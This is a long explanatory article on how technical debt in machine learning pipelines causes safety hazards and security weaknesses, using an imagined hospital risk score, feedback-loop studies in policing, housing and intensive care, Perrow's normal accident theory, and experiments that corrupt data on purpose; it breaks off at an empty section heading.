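# How technical debt in machine learning pipelines leads to safety hazards and security vulnerabilities

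## What technical debt is and how it could lead to harm

Technical debt is the extra work, expense and risk that a shortcut or postponed repair creates for the future of a system. Programmers have used the term since the 1990s, mostly for a problem of time and money, because code written in a hurry takes longer to change later. The consequences can be wider in machine learning, where a program, called a model, derives its behaviour from example data rather than from rules that someone wrote down. Hospitals, carmakers and banks now act on the output of such models, so a postponed repair may hurt a patient or let in an attacker, as well as slow down a programmer.

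The model is usually a small part of the pipeline the organisation runs, which goes from the data source through transformation and training to the model and whatever acts on its output. Technical debt can exist anywhere in that pipeline.

### The debt metaphor

In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, Ward Cunningham (1992) compared releasing first-time code to borrowing money. His team had developed a prototype into a program for managers of short-term securities. He thought a little debt was useful because it sped up development, as long as the team soon repaid it by rewriting the code. Until then, every minute of work on "not-quite-right code" was interest, and a team that never repaid the debt could come to a standstill.

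In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, a 2009 video, Cunningham said that debt built up when a team learned more and did not put that learning back into the program. He favoured code that expressed the programmer's current understanding as clearly as possible, even if that understanding was partial. He rejected the reading, common among bloggers, that a team could write code badly now and do a good job later. His account fits a trained model rather well, because the model reflects the world as it was in the training data and stays the same while the world and the owners' knowledge of it change.

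Researchers later agreed on a stricter definition at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. *Managing Technical Debt in Software Engineering* (Avgeriou, Kruchten and colleagues, 2016) defines debt as design or implementation choices that help in the short term but can make future changes more costly or impossible. It describes the impact of debt as "limited to internal system qualities", chiefly how easily a team can maintain and extend the software.

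Read literally, that excludes injury to a patient. But the same report counts "induced defects" and loss of quality as part of the interest, and a defect can injure someone. *Reframing Technical Debt* (Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2025), a manifesto from a later Dagstuhl workshop, keeps the 2016 definition and lists defects, security vulnerabilities and debt items as separate things that compete for a team's attention. Anyone who calls debt dangerous is therefore claiming that a shortcut led to a defect or weakness and that the defect or weakness led to harm, and each link needs its own evidence.

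### An imagined hospital risk score

Suppose a hospital gives every inpatient an hourly score for the risk of sudden decline. A model calculates the score from the patient database, which includes each patient's level of creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. The laboratory reports creatinine in micromoles per litre, but the model's developers worked in milligrams per decilitre, so a short script divides every value by 88.4. The script never checks the unit of the values it receives. Its author knew this and left a comment in the code: "TODO: read the unit from the record."

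Such a comment is self-admitted technical debt, meaning debt that developers acknowledge in their code comments, for example with "TODO" or "hack". Some studies, such as *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* (2026), also count admissions in issue trackers and in the notes that accompany code changes.

The hospital's script returns correct numbers for three years. Its debt is latent debt, which has no visible effect until something else changes or an attacker finds it. Latent debt is not unusual. The script at least has a comment, whereas Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues, in the report of the workshop that produced the 2025 manifesto, describe much of the debt in older industrial software as many years old, hidden and undocumented. They place it in design decisions that no analysis of the source code will reveal.

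The next step calculates features, the model's numerical inputs, such as the rise in creatinine over two days. It also replaces any creatinine value below 0.3 with 0.3, because the developers assumed that lower values were typing errors. When they trained the model, they calculated the features from complete records, including late results and corrections. On the wards, the hourly run has only the results that the laboratory has sent so far and fills the gaps with older values. This difference between how a team prepares inputs for training and how the live system prepares them is called training-serving skew.

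The model turns the features into a score between 0 and 1. Its reliance on creatinine is a data dependency, because the signal comes from elsewhere and may change without any change to the model's code. The patients may change too, for example if the hospital opens a kidney unit, or a new drug may change how a given creatinine level relates to a patient's prospects. Both are examples of drift, a change over time in the data a model receives or in the relation between those data and the outcome it predicts. If the hospital keeps using the old model after such a change, the model is stale.

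The hospital's system pages a nurse when a score exceeds 0.6. That threshold is one of about 200 settings spread across several files, and for many of them nobody remembers who chose the value or why. The hospital has configuration debt, which means its settings have become too numerous, too poorly documented or too little tested to change safely.

Last winter an analyst in another department found the file where the system logs its scores, and wrote a program that uses it to decide how many nurses each ward gets at night. Her program is an undeclared consumer, a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners. The components are now tightly coupled, meaning that a change in one quickly alters the behaviour of others. A new machine in the laboratory can change the score, the pages and the night roster without anyone looking at the numbers along the way.

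### Why machine learning is prone to debt

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written by engineers at Google, is the best-known account of such debt. It argues that machine learning has all the maintenance problems of ordinary code and a further set of its own.

The behaviour of a machine learning system depends on its data as well as its code. Programmers normally keep software manageable by dividing it into parts with strict boundaries, so that they can change one part without affecting the rest. But developers use machine learning when they can't specify the desired behaviour without relying on outside data, so changing the data changes the behaviour even if the code stays the same. The model also mixes its inputs, so if the values of one feature shift, retraining may change the weights of all the others. Changing a setting or the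 way the training data are sampled may have the same effect. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

The other reason is that the debt exists at the level of the system. Each script in the hospital might pass a careful code review, because the problem is in how the scripts depend on one another. Compilers can list the code a program depends on, but comparable tools for data dependencies were far less common in 2015, so long chains of these dependencies could grow unnoticed. The usual ways of reducing technical debt, such as tidying code and adding tests to single components, do not fix this kind of problem.

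Sculley and colleagues then name the forms that the debt takes. An unstable data dependency is an input that comes from another system and changes its behaviour over time. Even an improvement to the input can do damage. If the hospital's old analyser read creatinine slightly too high, the model will have been fitted to inflated values, and when a technician corrects the analyser, every kidney patient will appear a little healthier than the day before. A team can freeze a copy of the input until it has checked the new version, but then it must maintain several versions, and the frozen one may go out of date.

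"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes undeclared consumers, programs that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge, as "expensive at best and dangerous at worst" because they create a hidden tight coupling to the model. The owners may improve the model's output and disrupt one of these programs without realizing it. The paper argues that engineers with a deadline will use whatever signal is at hand unless access restrictions stop them.

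Three forms of technical debt occur in the code around the model. Glue code carries data into and out of a general-purpose package, and it tends to tie the system to that package's peculiarities. A mature system might be at most 5% machine learning code and at least 95% glue code. A pipeline jungle is data preparation code that has grown piece by piece into a tangle of extracts, joins and sampling steps, often with intermediate files. Dead experimental code consists of branches left in production code after old experiments. Each branch was easy to add, but eventually there are too many combinations of branches to test.

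The last type is configuration debt. A mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code, and the configuration gets messy. In the paper's examples, the system logged one feature wrongly for a few days in September, another feature does not exist before a certain date, and a third is missing in live use and needs substitutes. Decision thresholds are a related weak point. If someone set the hospital's 0.6 threshold by hand and the team then retrains the model, 0.6 may no longer pick out the same patients.

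The paper provides little evidence of harm. It draws on the experience of engineers at one company, reports no counts, and acknowledges that the metaphor provides no strict metric to track over time. It focuses mainly on slow and expensive maintenance. The only accident it cites is the trading loss at the American firm Knight Capital, which it says was "apparently" caused by obsolete experimental code. It does, however, describe a set of mechanisms precisely enough that others can look for them.

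Researchers have since added to this list. *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2025) reports that a mapping study by Bogner and colleagues identified data, model, configuration and ethics debt in 21 earlier studies. *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* anticipates new forms of debt in software that lets language models call tools and work with one another, such as dependence on the exact wording of prompts. So far, this is only a hypothesis in a study plan.

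The British and American cyber security agencies, NCSC and CISA, and their partners also say in *Guidelines for secure AI system development* (2023) that providers' levels of technical debt "are likely to be high", because development is rapid and settled protocols and interfaces are lacking. The guidelines give no measurements to support this and cite an earlier Google paper on machine learning debt. They show that security professionals accept the argument, but they don't independently confirm it.

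### Two paths to harm

On the accident path, a change causes a pipeline with technical debt to fail silently, and someone acts on the wrong output. For example, the hospital laboratory might install a new analyser one night that reports creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. A patient with failing kidneys has a value of 5.0, about five times the normal level. The script, still written for the old unit, divides this by 88.4 and outputs 0.06. The cleaning step handles that as a typing error and raises it to 0.3, which would suggest healthy kidneys. The two-day trend then shows a sharp recovery, and the score drops to 0.2.

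This is a silent failure, meaning that the system produces a wrong output without crashing or showing a warning. The nurse gets no page. Because scores are low across the kidney ward, the staffing program sends one of the ward's night nurses elsewhere.

As soon as the new analyser goes live, the hospital has a safety hazard, which is a system state that can lead to harm without anyone intending it. The hazard may not cause harm, though. A doctor who reads the laboratory result directly will see 5.0 and act on it. Another patient's score may depend mostly on blood pressure and barely change. How far an error spreads depends on how strongly each step responds to the one before it, and people often stop it from spreading.

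Missing monitoring can also be technical debt. Sculley and colleagues suggest comparing the distribution of predictions with that of actual outcomes, setting limits on automated actions that trigger an alert when reached, and passing every upstream alert to the systems downstream. They acknowledge that the comparison is not a complete test, since a model that always predicts the average would pass it. In the hospital example, it would probably have detected the effect of the new analyser within days. If the team had planned such a check but never built it, the missing check is a second debt, which explains why the failure lasted but not why it began.

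An attacker can exploit technical debt even if nothing changes in the laboratory or anywhere else. Suppose the hospital's team once gave every job in the pipeline the same account, with permission to alter any file, and put off creating separate ones. The account's password is still in the code of an abandoned experiment. This is a security vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can use to read, alter or disrupt a system. Someone who finds the password can copy patient records, a harm that doesn't involve the model. They can also change the divisor in the conversion script, and tight coupling will carry the false values to the pagers and the roster, just as it carried the accidental error.

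NCSC and CISA warn that attackers may tamper with models or data during or after training, and may deliberately corrupt the training data, which is known as data poisoning. A model file from a third party may also contain code that runs when a system loads it. To protect against tampering, their guidelines recommend access controls on training and processing pipelines, and cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint that lets any system using a model check that it has the genuine file. Hurried teams postpone these measures, which also do not protect undeclared consumers, programs that use a model without its owners' knowledge, because the owners cannot send them a hash or a warning.

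Three years without an accident suggest that the changes that would trigger the hospital's latent debt are uncommon. That record is much weaker evidence that an attack is unlikely, because an attacker can search for the weak spot and choose when to exploit it. Yet an accident and an attack may look identical from the ward. A sudden fall in creatinine could mean a new analyser, a real change in the patients or an intruder. Under the guidelines, operators should therefore watch for both intrusions and natural drift.

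### What does not count as debt

If the script's author had multiplied by 88.4 instead of dividing, the scores would have been absurd from the first hour. That would be an ordinary bug, a mistake that saved no one any time and gives wrong results under the conditions the code was written for. Technical debt works at first but makes a later failure more likely. A bug becomes technical debt when a team knows about it and leaves it in place, because the team is then postponing a repair.

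It is harder to tell whether drift counts as debt. If an epidemic fills the wards with a disease that no training record contains, the score will misjudge those patients in the first weeks, though not because of any shortcut. Cunningham's account of debt suggests that if the hospital learns of these errors and keeps the old model anyway, the gap between what it knows and what the model reflects is debt. A team that never checked its model could say it didn't know about the errors, but that is a poor excuse if it had put off checking.

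Technical debt also does not include a model that was poor from the start, perhaps because its developers had data from too few patients or trained it to predict the wrong thing. An organisation can distinguish such a model from one that decayed only if it has a measurement of the model's performance from around the time of release, and many organisations will not have that measurement.

Technical debt need not be intentional. Avgeriou and colleagues found in 2016 that teams often take it on without meaning to. In *Technical Debt*, the software writer Martin Fowler reports that people regularly argue over which flaws count as debt. He prefers to ask whether a team took the debt on deliberately and whether doing so was prudent or reckless. The 2025 manifesto states, "Not everything detrimental to a software engineering project is Technical Debt," but it also holds that all software systems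 contain some. If that is right, an investigator would find debt in any system, whether or not it had failed.

### Four questions for every case

Four questions help to separate a case in which debt did damage from one that merely resembles it.

1. **Did a shortcut or postponed repair exist beforehand?** The best answer is a trace with a date before the failure, such as a code comment, an overdue update or an audit finding. The hospital's "TODO" would do. A verdict after the event that the system was badly built is weaker, because hindsight makes most systems look badly built.

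2. **Did coupling carry its effect?** Someone should be able to name the route, from the changed unit to the feature, the score and the missing page. If the fault stayed inside one component, the case may still involve debt, but it tells us little about pipelines.

3. **Does the record show that it caused the failure or enabled the attack?** An experiment can answer this by introducing one fault and holding everything else fixed. An investigation can answer it from logs and from the code that was running at the time. A list of debts next to a description of the failure cannot.

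4. **Does the evidence show harm, or only a worse measurement?** A model that scores lower on stored records has got worse by some measure. A patient who missed treatment, a crash, a financial loss or a stolen set of records is harm, and getting from the former to the latter takes evidence about what people did with the output.

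## Theory and simulation: how a local change spreads through a pipeline

Arithmetic is often enough to find out whether a fault in one part of a pipeline could reach the output. An analyst can write down a chain of components, change one and calculate the output. If the output is wrong, the fault can spread that far. The calculation doesn't measure how often this happens in real pipelines, because whoever writes the example also chooses the size of the fault and the probability that it occurs. Simulations have the same limit, even when they start from real records.

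### Changing anything changes everything

The CACE principle is easiest to see with two inputs that measure the same thing. Suppose a model estimates the temperature of a cold store from two equally accurate thermometers. Training gives each a weight of about 0.5. The first thermometer begins to wear out, and its error variance quadruples. When the team retrains the model, the weights move to about 0.2 and 0.8, because the best combination weights each thermometer by the inverse of its error variance. The model now depends far more on the second thermometer, even though that thermometer hasn't changed. If it later reads 5 degrees too high, the estimate will be 4 degrees too high, instead of 2.5 with the original weights.

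Sculley and colleagues write that "no inputs are ever really independent" and that adding or removing an input can have the same effect as changing one. In their example, a company replaces its product numbers but leaves both the old and new ones in a model to ease the transition. The model keeps using the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills them in, and the model loses a signal it could have done without if the team had removed it properly. They recommend looking for such inputs by regularly testing the model with each feature left out in turn.

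A change can also do damage without any retraining, as with the hospital's corrected analyser. Suppose the true relation is y = 10x, but the sensor that measures x reads 10% too high, so the model receives s = 1.1x. Training produces the rule y = 9.09s, since 10 divided by 1.1 is 9.09, and the predictions are correct. Then a technician corrects the sensor, and s now equals x. The model still multiplies s by 9.09, so every prediction is about 9% too low. When x is 100, the true value is 1,000 and the model predicts 909.

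The consequences of the error depend on how the next component uses the prediction. An alarm set to sound when the prediction passes 950 should sound once x exceeds 95. After the correction, it stays silent until x exceeds 104.5, so it fails completely between those two values and is unaffected elsewhere.

Retraining may only partly solve the problem. If half of the training records predate the correction, an ordinary least-squares fit gives a multiplier of about 9.5, which leaves the predictions 5% too low. To do better, the team has to know when the technician corrected the sensor, and a hurried organisation may not have recorded the date.

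### Repairs that make the output worse

Nobody knew about the original error in the sensor example, but in a correction cascade, a team finds an error and works around it. Suppose model A overestimates patients' hospital stays by 2 days. Another team needs accurate figures quickly, so it trains model B to subtract 2 days from A's output. B's estimates are correct at first, but if A's owners later remove the bias, B will still subtract 2 days and its estimates will be 2 days too low.

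In the general case that Sculley and colleagues describe, a team has a model for one problem, needs to solve a slightly different one, and trains a small model to correct the first. Other teams may then stack more corrections on top. Eventually the system reaches an "improvement deadlock", in which making any single component more accurate makes the whole system less accurate. A manager who judges changes by the final output will reasonably reject the repair to A, so the original error becomes permanent. Sculley and colleagues suggest either giving A extra features that let it tell the cases apart or training a separate model, despite the extra work.

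Model B is clearly technical debt, but the error lasts only until B changes. If the two teams coordinate, they can retrain B on the day they repair A. The danger is greatest when B is an undeclared consumer.

One remedy in the paper is to isolate several models and combine their answers. This often works because the models' errors are unrelated and partly cancel out, but improving one model can still make the combined answer worse. Suppose two models each have errors with a standard deviation of 2. If the errors are uncorrelated, the standard deviation for the average of the two models is about 1.4. A team then improves the first model, reducing its standard deviation to 1.8, but the new version tends to make the same mistakes as the second model, with a correlation of 0.5. The standard deviation for the average rises to about 1.6.

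### Small faults and shared causes

A longer pipeline also has more stages where a fault can start. Suppose a pipeline has ten stages, each with a 1% chance per month of developing a fault that nobody detects. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one in a given month is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. Over a year, it is 1 − 0.99^120, or about 70%.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed 1% monthly chance per stage. At 0.1% the yearly figure is 11%, and at 2% it is 91%. None of these figures is a probability of harm, because an undetected fault might not hurt anyone.

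The other assumption is that stages fail independently, which is false when they are coupled. Suppose that all ten stages use the same software library to read dates, that the library goes wrong in 1% of months, and that the stages have no other faults. Each stage is as reliable as before, but all ten now fail in the same months.

| | Ten independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty stages per month | 0.1 | 0.1 |
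| At least one faulty stage in a month | 9.6% | 1% |
| At least one faulty stage in a year | 70% | 11% |
| All ten stages faulty in the same month | 1 in 100 billion billion | 1% |

So coupling can make failures less frequent but much more serious. This matters most for safeguards. Suppose a stage and the check that monitors it each fail in 1% of months. If the failures are independent, both will fail together in one month out of 10,000. If a shared library causes all the failures, both will fail together in one month out of 100. A team that overlooks the shared library and multiplies the two probabilities will underestimate the chance of joint failure by a factor of 100.

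Coupling can also let one fault cause the next. In the imagined hospital, the cleaning step went wrong only because the conversion script had passed on impossible values.

### Models that shape their own data

So far each change has travelled in one direction, from the source to the output. In a feedback loop, the output also affects the data that the model later receives. Sculley and colleagues distinguish direct loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data, from hidden loops, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world. The two systems can have different owners. For example, a bug in one investment company's share-price model could change what that company buys, and therefore the prices that a rival's model is trained on. Loops are harder to notice when they act slowly, for instance because the model is rarely updated.

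*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a direct feedback loop as an urn of coloured balls. A city has one police officer and two areas, A and B, and aims to divide patrols between them in proportion to crime. The balls of each colour stand for the recorded crimes in one area. Every day someone draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. Crimes in the other area go unrecorded.

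Suppose the two areas have equal crime, but the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B. The officer will go to A on 60% of days and find 60% of the new crimes there, which appears to confirm the starting figures. The model can never learn that the areas have equal crime. Its long-run estimate is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball for each area, every long-run split of the officer's time is equally likely, so in one run out of five the officer ends up spending at least 90% of the time in one area.

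If the crime rates differ, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. With n balls and a crime rate of λ for each area, the chance that the next new ball belongs to A is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B),

when it should be λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). The first formula counts past patrols as though they were evidence of crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that with rates of 10% and 11% the share of patrols in the second area tends to 100%. This is a result about the infinitely long run, however. From an equal start, the second area's count would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before the first area's share fell to a tenth.

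Patrols concentrate in one area faster when the gap between the areas is wider or the memory is shorter. Another simulation ran the urn with drug crime figures from Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day, so that old records faded. The busier of the two areas with the most recorded incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share rose to 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

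Real police forces also hear about crime from residents. Giving residents' reports and officers' discoveries equal weight reduced the error but did not eliminate it. With the Oakland rates, the paper's formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols, which is only about three percentage points too many. But the calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate wherever the police go, and the paper acknowledges that crime reporting is noisy and uneven.

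The paper proposes discarding some of the discovered crimes. If the officer goes to A 90% of the time, the system ignores 90% of the crimes found in A and 10% of those found in B. With this filter, the urn settled near the correct split. The paper also simulates PredPol, a commercial policing program. Its predictions fluctuated wildly from run to run without the filter, but stayed near the correct ratio with it, though they were still noisy. The filter needs a record of how likely each patrol was, which a team in a hurry might not keep. The paper contains no evidence on how any police force used the predictions.

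### When the test score improves for the wrong reason

A feedback loop may make a pricing model look successful, so it can be harder to notice than a loop in a policing model, which produces lopsided patrols. Khritankov (2021), in *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems*, simulated a service that estimates house prices, using the well-known Boston housing data. The first model trained on part of the oldest 30% of the records. For each later house, the user either ignored the estimate and paid the original price, or chose a price close to the estimate. Each new sale then replaced the oldest one in the data. The service retrained its model after a fixed number of sales, such as 20.

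Khritankov measured accuracy on sales the model had not trained on, using R², the share of the variation in prices that a model explains. When most users followed the estimates closely, R² climbed towards a perfect 1.0 because more and more of the prices in the test data were copies of the model's own estimates, not because the model had learned anything new about houses. When fewer than half the users followed them, R² sometimes failed to reach 1.0 or even fell.

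Monitoring can miss this problem. Testing on held-out data, which is standard practice, would have shown steady improvement here. Comparing predictions with actual sale prices would have been no better, because the predictions were setting the prices. Khritankov suggests keeping a simple baseline model for comparison and treating any improvement in the baseline's score over time as a warning. He calls the work a concept paper and says the suggestions still need to be tried on real systems.

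Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning Systems*, put this on a firmer mathematical footing. They write the process as

fₜ₊₁ = Dₜ(fₜ),

where fₜ is the probability distribution of the data at step t, and Dₜ stands for a round of sampling, training, predicting and acting on the predictions. They then look at the distribution of the model's errors. In the simplest case with one variable, it has the form

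fₜ(x) = ψₜ f₀(ψₜ x).

The number ψₜ controls the spread of the errors. At ψₜ = 2, errors are half as large as at the start. They shrink toward zero if ψₜ grows without limit, and they grow without limit if ψₜ falls to zero. If ψₜ settles at a positive, finite value, the loop stops changing the data.

The experiments produced all three outcomes. When every user copied the prediction exactly, errors shrank towards zero. When every user started from the prediction but added a lot of random variation, errors grew. When only one user in ten used the prediction, errors hardly changed. Zero error here means that the predictions match data the model helped to create, so they may still be wrong about the world. Veprikov and colleagues tested only linear regression models on two synthetic data sets, so the thresholds at which a real service would move from one outcome to another are unknown.

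*Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) analytically models a pricing algorithm trained on sales that it has influenced. The algorithm underestimates its own error, and sellers come to rely on it too much. Sale prices can then lose all connection with what buyers want, and under some conditions sellers do worse than they would with no algorithm. The study checked the model's components using data from the property website Zillow, but the complete disconnect between prices and what buyers want remains a theoretical result.

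### Successful alerts and spoiled records

In hospitals, a model that works can start a feedback loop. Suppose that 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of test results would die without early treatment. A model recognises the pattern and alerts the doctors, who treat these patients early and save 20 of the 40. The records now show 20 deaths per 100 such patients, so a model retrained on them will estimate the risk at 20%. If the alert threshold is 30%, doctors will get no alert for the next 100 patients, who will then miss early treatment, and 40 of them will die.

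Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), tested how much this matters. Using data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston, they simulated what would have happened if doctors had used predictive models. They varied how often the doctors followed the models' advice and how well the treatment worked. They fixed each model's sensitivity at 90%, meaning that it flagged 90% of the patients who had the outcome it was meant to predict. They then measured specificity, the share of the other patients whom the model did not flag.

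After a single round of retraining, a model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity. In the worst case, a model that had originally left 80 of every 100 survivors unflagged would leave only 49 unflagged and raise false alarms for the other 51. In another simulation, a hospital first used a model that predicted acute kidney injury and then built one that predicted death. The second model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, because doctors who prevented kidney injuries had also prevented some of the deaths that usually follow. When the hospital introduced both models together, each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%.

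According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a news summary of the study, later models did worse than the original in every scenario. Retraining is the standard repair for a stale model, but it can make the model worse if the hospital has put off recording which patients' care the predictions changed. In the Mount Sinai press release *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems promptly start tracking those patients. His colleague Girish Nadkarni adds that predictive models need regular maintenance but should not be considered unreliable.

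The admissions in this study were real, but the alerts, the doctors' responses and the benefits of treatment were simulated. The results span wide ranges because, as Vaid and colleagues acknowledge, hospitals rarely know in advance how many doctors will follow a model or how much good it will do. Studies that measure how models decay on real data provide a separate kind of evidence.

### Must complex systems have accidents?

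The sociologist Charles Perrow made a much broader claim about connected systems in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he developed after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In an encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, he describes a complex system as one whose parts can interact in ways its designers did not foresee. If the system is also tightly coupled, with little slack or time to intervene, a failure spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow argued that such a system will eventually have an accident, however careful its staff are. He called these accidents "normal" because he thought they were inescapable, though he accepted that they might be very rare.

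The Three Mile Island accident involved four failures, three of which had happened before. The operators could easily have dealt with each failure separately. The combination produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

Machine learning pipelines have several of the features that Perrow lists as signs of complexity, including feedback loops, indirect information and shared components. Some pipelines are also tightly coupled. For example, a score that automatically pages a nurse leaves less time to catch a mistake than a weekly report that an analyst reads first.

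Perrow's theory applies only partly to technical debt. He separates system accidents, which can happen without anyone doing anything seriously wrong, from the far more common accidents in which a component fails and someone could have prevented it. He places the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger outside his theory because both involved large, avoidable mistakes. An accident caused by postponing a repair the team knew about would probably be outside it too. Debt has a smaller role in the theory, as a source of small failures. Perrow says that pressure to produce creates more of them, and each one can combine with the others.

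Researchers on high-reliability organisations replied that some dangerous systems operate for years with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grids and firefighting teams, and credited training, a shared commitment to safety, learning from near misses and backups. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that these systems were not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, which leaves time to correct mistakes. On a carrier in peacetime, the crew can delay or divert a landing. The good record of these systems therefore seems to support Perrow.

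But Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. He was right that an extra safeguard adds complexity and may itself cause an accident. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The hospital's cleaning rule was also a safeguard, but it hid the conversion error. Engineers can instead remove hazards, simplify the design or loosen the connections between components. In a pipeline, that might mean deleting unused inputs or closing off access to the score file.

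The same paper points out that components can cause an accident by interacting unsafely, even when none of them has failed. The corrected sensor and the repaired model A are both examples, and a team that looks only for broken parts would find nothing wrong with either.

Among other critics of Perrow's theory, Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, give two reasons why it does not appear falsifiable. A long record without accidents cannot refute it, because an accident may still happen. Analysts can also often draw the system's boundaries so that an event does or does not count as a normal accident. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory to people who design and run technology, since society tends to ignore its warning. Hopkins is harsher in *The limits of normal accident theory*, arguing that the theory covers only a very small category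 of accidents, rests on ill-defined concepts and appears to be wrong in some crucial respects.

Even if Perrow is right that such accidents must happen, his theory doesn't predict how often they will. His own examples show that dangerous faults can occur many times without causing a disaster. After a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because conditions such as the wind or the time of day were different.

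Perrow also noticed that when investigators find two conditions at a plant that has had an accident, they blame those conditions, and nobody visits the plants that have both but have never had an accident. For technical debt, the equivalent check would be to count the pipelines that have unchecked units, forgotten settings and undeclared consumers but have run for years without hurting anyone.

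## Controlled experiments: pipelines broken and attacked on purpose

When researchers introduce a defect into a working pipeline and compare the output before and after, they know exactly what changed, so this is better evidence of cause than most accident reports. However, none of these experiments went beyond the model's output to track how a wrong prediction affected a patient or customer.

### Dirty data before and after release

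Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, added increasing amounts of error to nine tabular datasets, including 1,000 loans from a German bank, 1,460 house sales in Ames, Iowa, and 15,157 listings for used Volkswagens. The six kinds of error were several names for the same thing, missing values, wrong inputs, wrong values in the column the model learns to predict, duplicate records, and unequal numbers of examples per category. They tested 15 common algorithms and averaged five runs for each level of error.

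The researchers corrupted the training data, the test data or both. The test data stand in for what a model receives in use, so corrupting only the test data simulates a pipeline that breaks after release.

To represent missing values, the team inserted impossible placeholders, such as −1 for an age. The effect depended heavily on whether the placeholders were in the training data, the test data or both. When only the training data contained them, most models that sort records into categories lost surprisingly little accuracy. When only the test data contained them, accuracy fell faster and ended up below that of a rule that always picks the most common answer. These models did better when both datasets contained placeholders. Models that predict a number, such as a price, became much less accurate in all three cases, but they too did worst when only the test data contained placeholders.

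For example, suppose a simple price model subtracts $800 from a car's value for each year of age. If the age of a ten-year-old car goes missing and the pipeline writes −1, the model overvalues the car by $8,800. With −1,000 as the placeholder, the error would be $808,000. A model trained on data containing the placeholder has had a chance to adjust to it. When the placeholder appears only after training, the mismatch is called training-serving skew. In these experiments, such skew often did more damage than the same errors did when they were also present in training.

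Many of the other errors hardly mattered. Duplicates had little effect except in small data sets. For most of the classification algorithms, flipping up to 20% of the training labels lowered the F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, by no more than 10%. Technical debt from putting off the removal of duplicates in a large table may therefore never do much harm.

An ordinary accuracy check would miss the most harmful arrangement if the team drew its test records from the same clean store as its training records. Mislabelled test records can also make the check inaccurate. When Budach and colleagues mislabelled another 20% of the test records, models looked up to about 10% worse than they were, which might lead a team to reject a good model.

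The injected errors were random, though. Values went missing without any pattern, and the noise added to numbers averaged zero, so some of it cancelled out. A wrong unit, like the one in the imagined hospital, shifts every value in the same direction, so random noise is a poor guide to its effects.

### One wrong step on a phone

In *ML-EXray*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) studied errors that affect every input to models trained on large computers and then installed on phones and other small devices. The app's programmers have to write new code that prepares each image exactly as the training code did. They may have to guess how, because the model's developers often leave no record.

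The team asked engineers who ship such products which steps go wrong. They then ran several well-known image classifiers on Pixel phones, introducing one mistake at a time. The test photographs came from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection.

| Mistake in preparing the image | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A different method of resizing | 1–3% |
| Colour channels in the wrong order, such as blue for red | 7–19% |
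| Pixel values on the wrong scale | Up to about 20% |
| Image turned by 90 degrees | 21–39% |

The mistake in scale is easy to make because some models expect pixel values from −1 (black) to 1 (white), while others expect values from 0 to 1. If an app sends values from 0 to 1 to a model that expects −1 to 1, black (0) becomes medium grey, medium grey (0.5) becomes light grey, and white (1) stays white. The model receives a washed-out picture but still recognises many objects, so the app seems to work.

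None of these mismatches produces an error message, and an accuracy test on the developers' own computers would not reveal them, because the fault is in the phone's code. To find them, the team has to run labelled images through the phone and compare the results with those of the original pipeline. Qiu and colleagues report that engineers without suitable tools can take weeks or months to find such a fault.

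The size of the effect depends on the task. For models that locate objects in a picture, the wrong colour order or scale lowered the score on the usual measure by at most 4%, and the wrong resizing method lowered it by only 0.1%. Models that outline objects or judge the mood of a text were also less sensitive.

Accidentally swapping two colours is an ordinary bug. The technical debt is the lack of documentation at the handover, which saves the model's developers an afternoon but leaves every later programmer to guess. The experiment measured the effect of a wrong guess, but not how often missing documentation leads to one.

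The team also found two faults that nobody had planted. Developers often shrink a model for a phone by converting its 32-bit numbers to 8-bit integers. After this conversion, some versions of MobileNet, a popular image classifier, got every image wrong. The researchers compared the output of each layer with a reference version, traced the failures to two operations in the TensorFlow software, and reported them to its developers. A model that is always wrong is easier to notice than one that has lost 7% of its accuracy to a colour mix-up, which could stay in use for years.

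### Equal test scores, different behaviour

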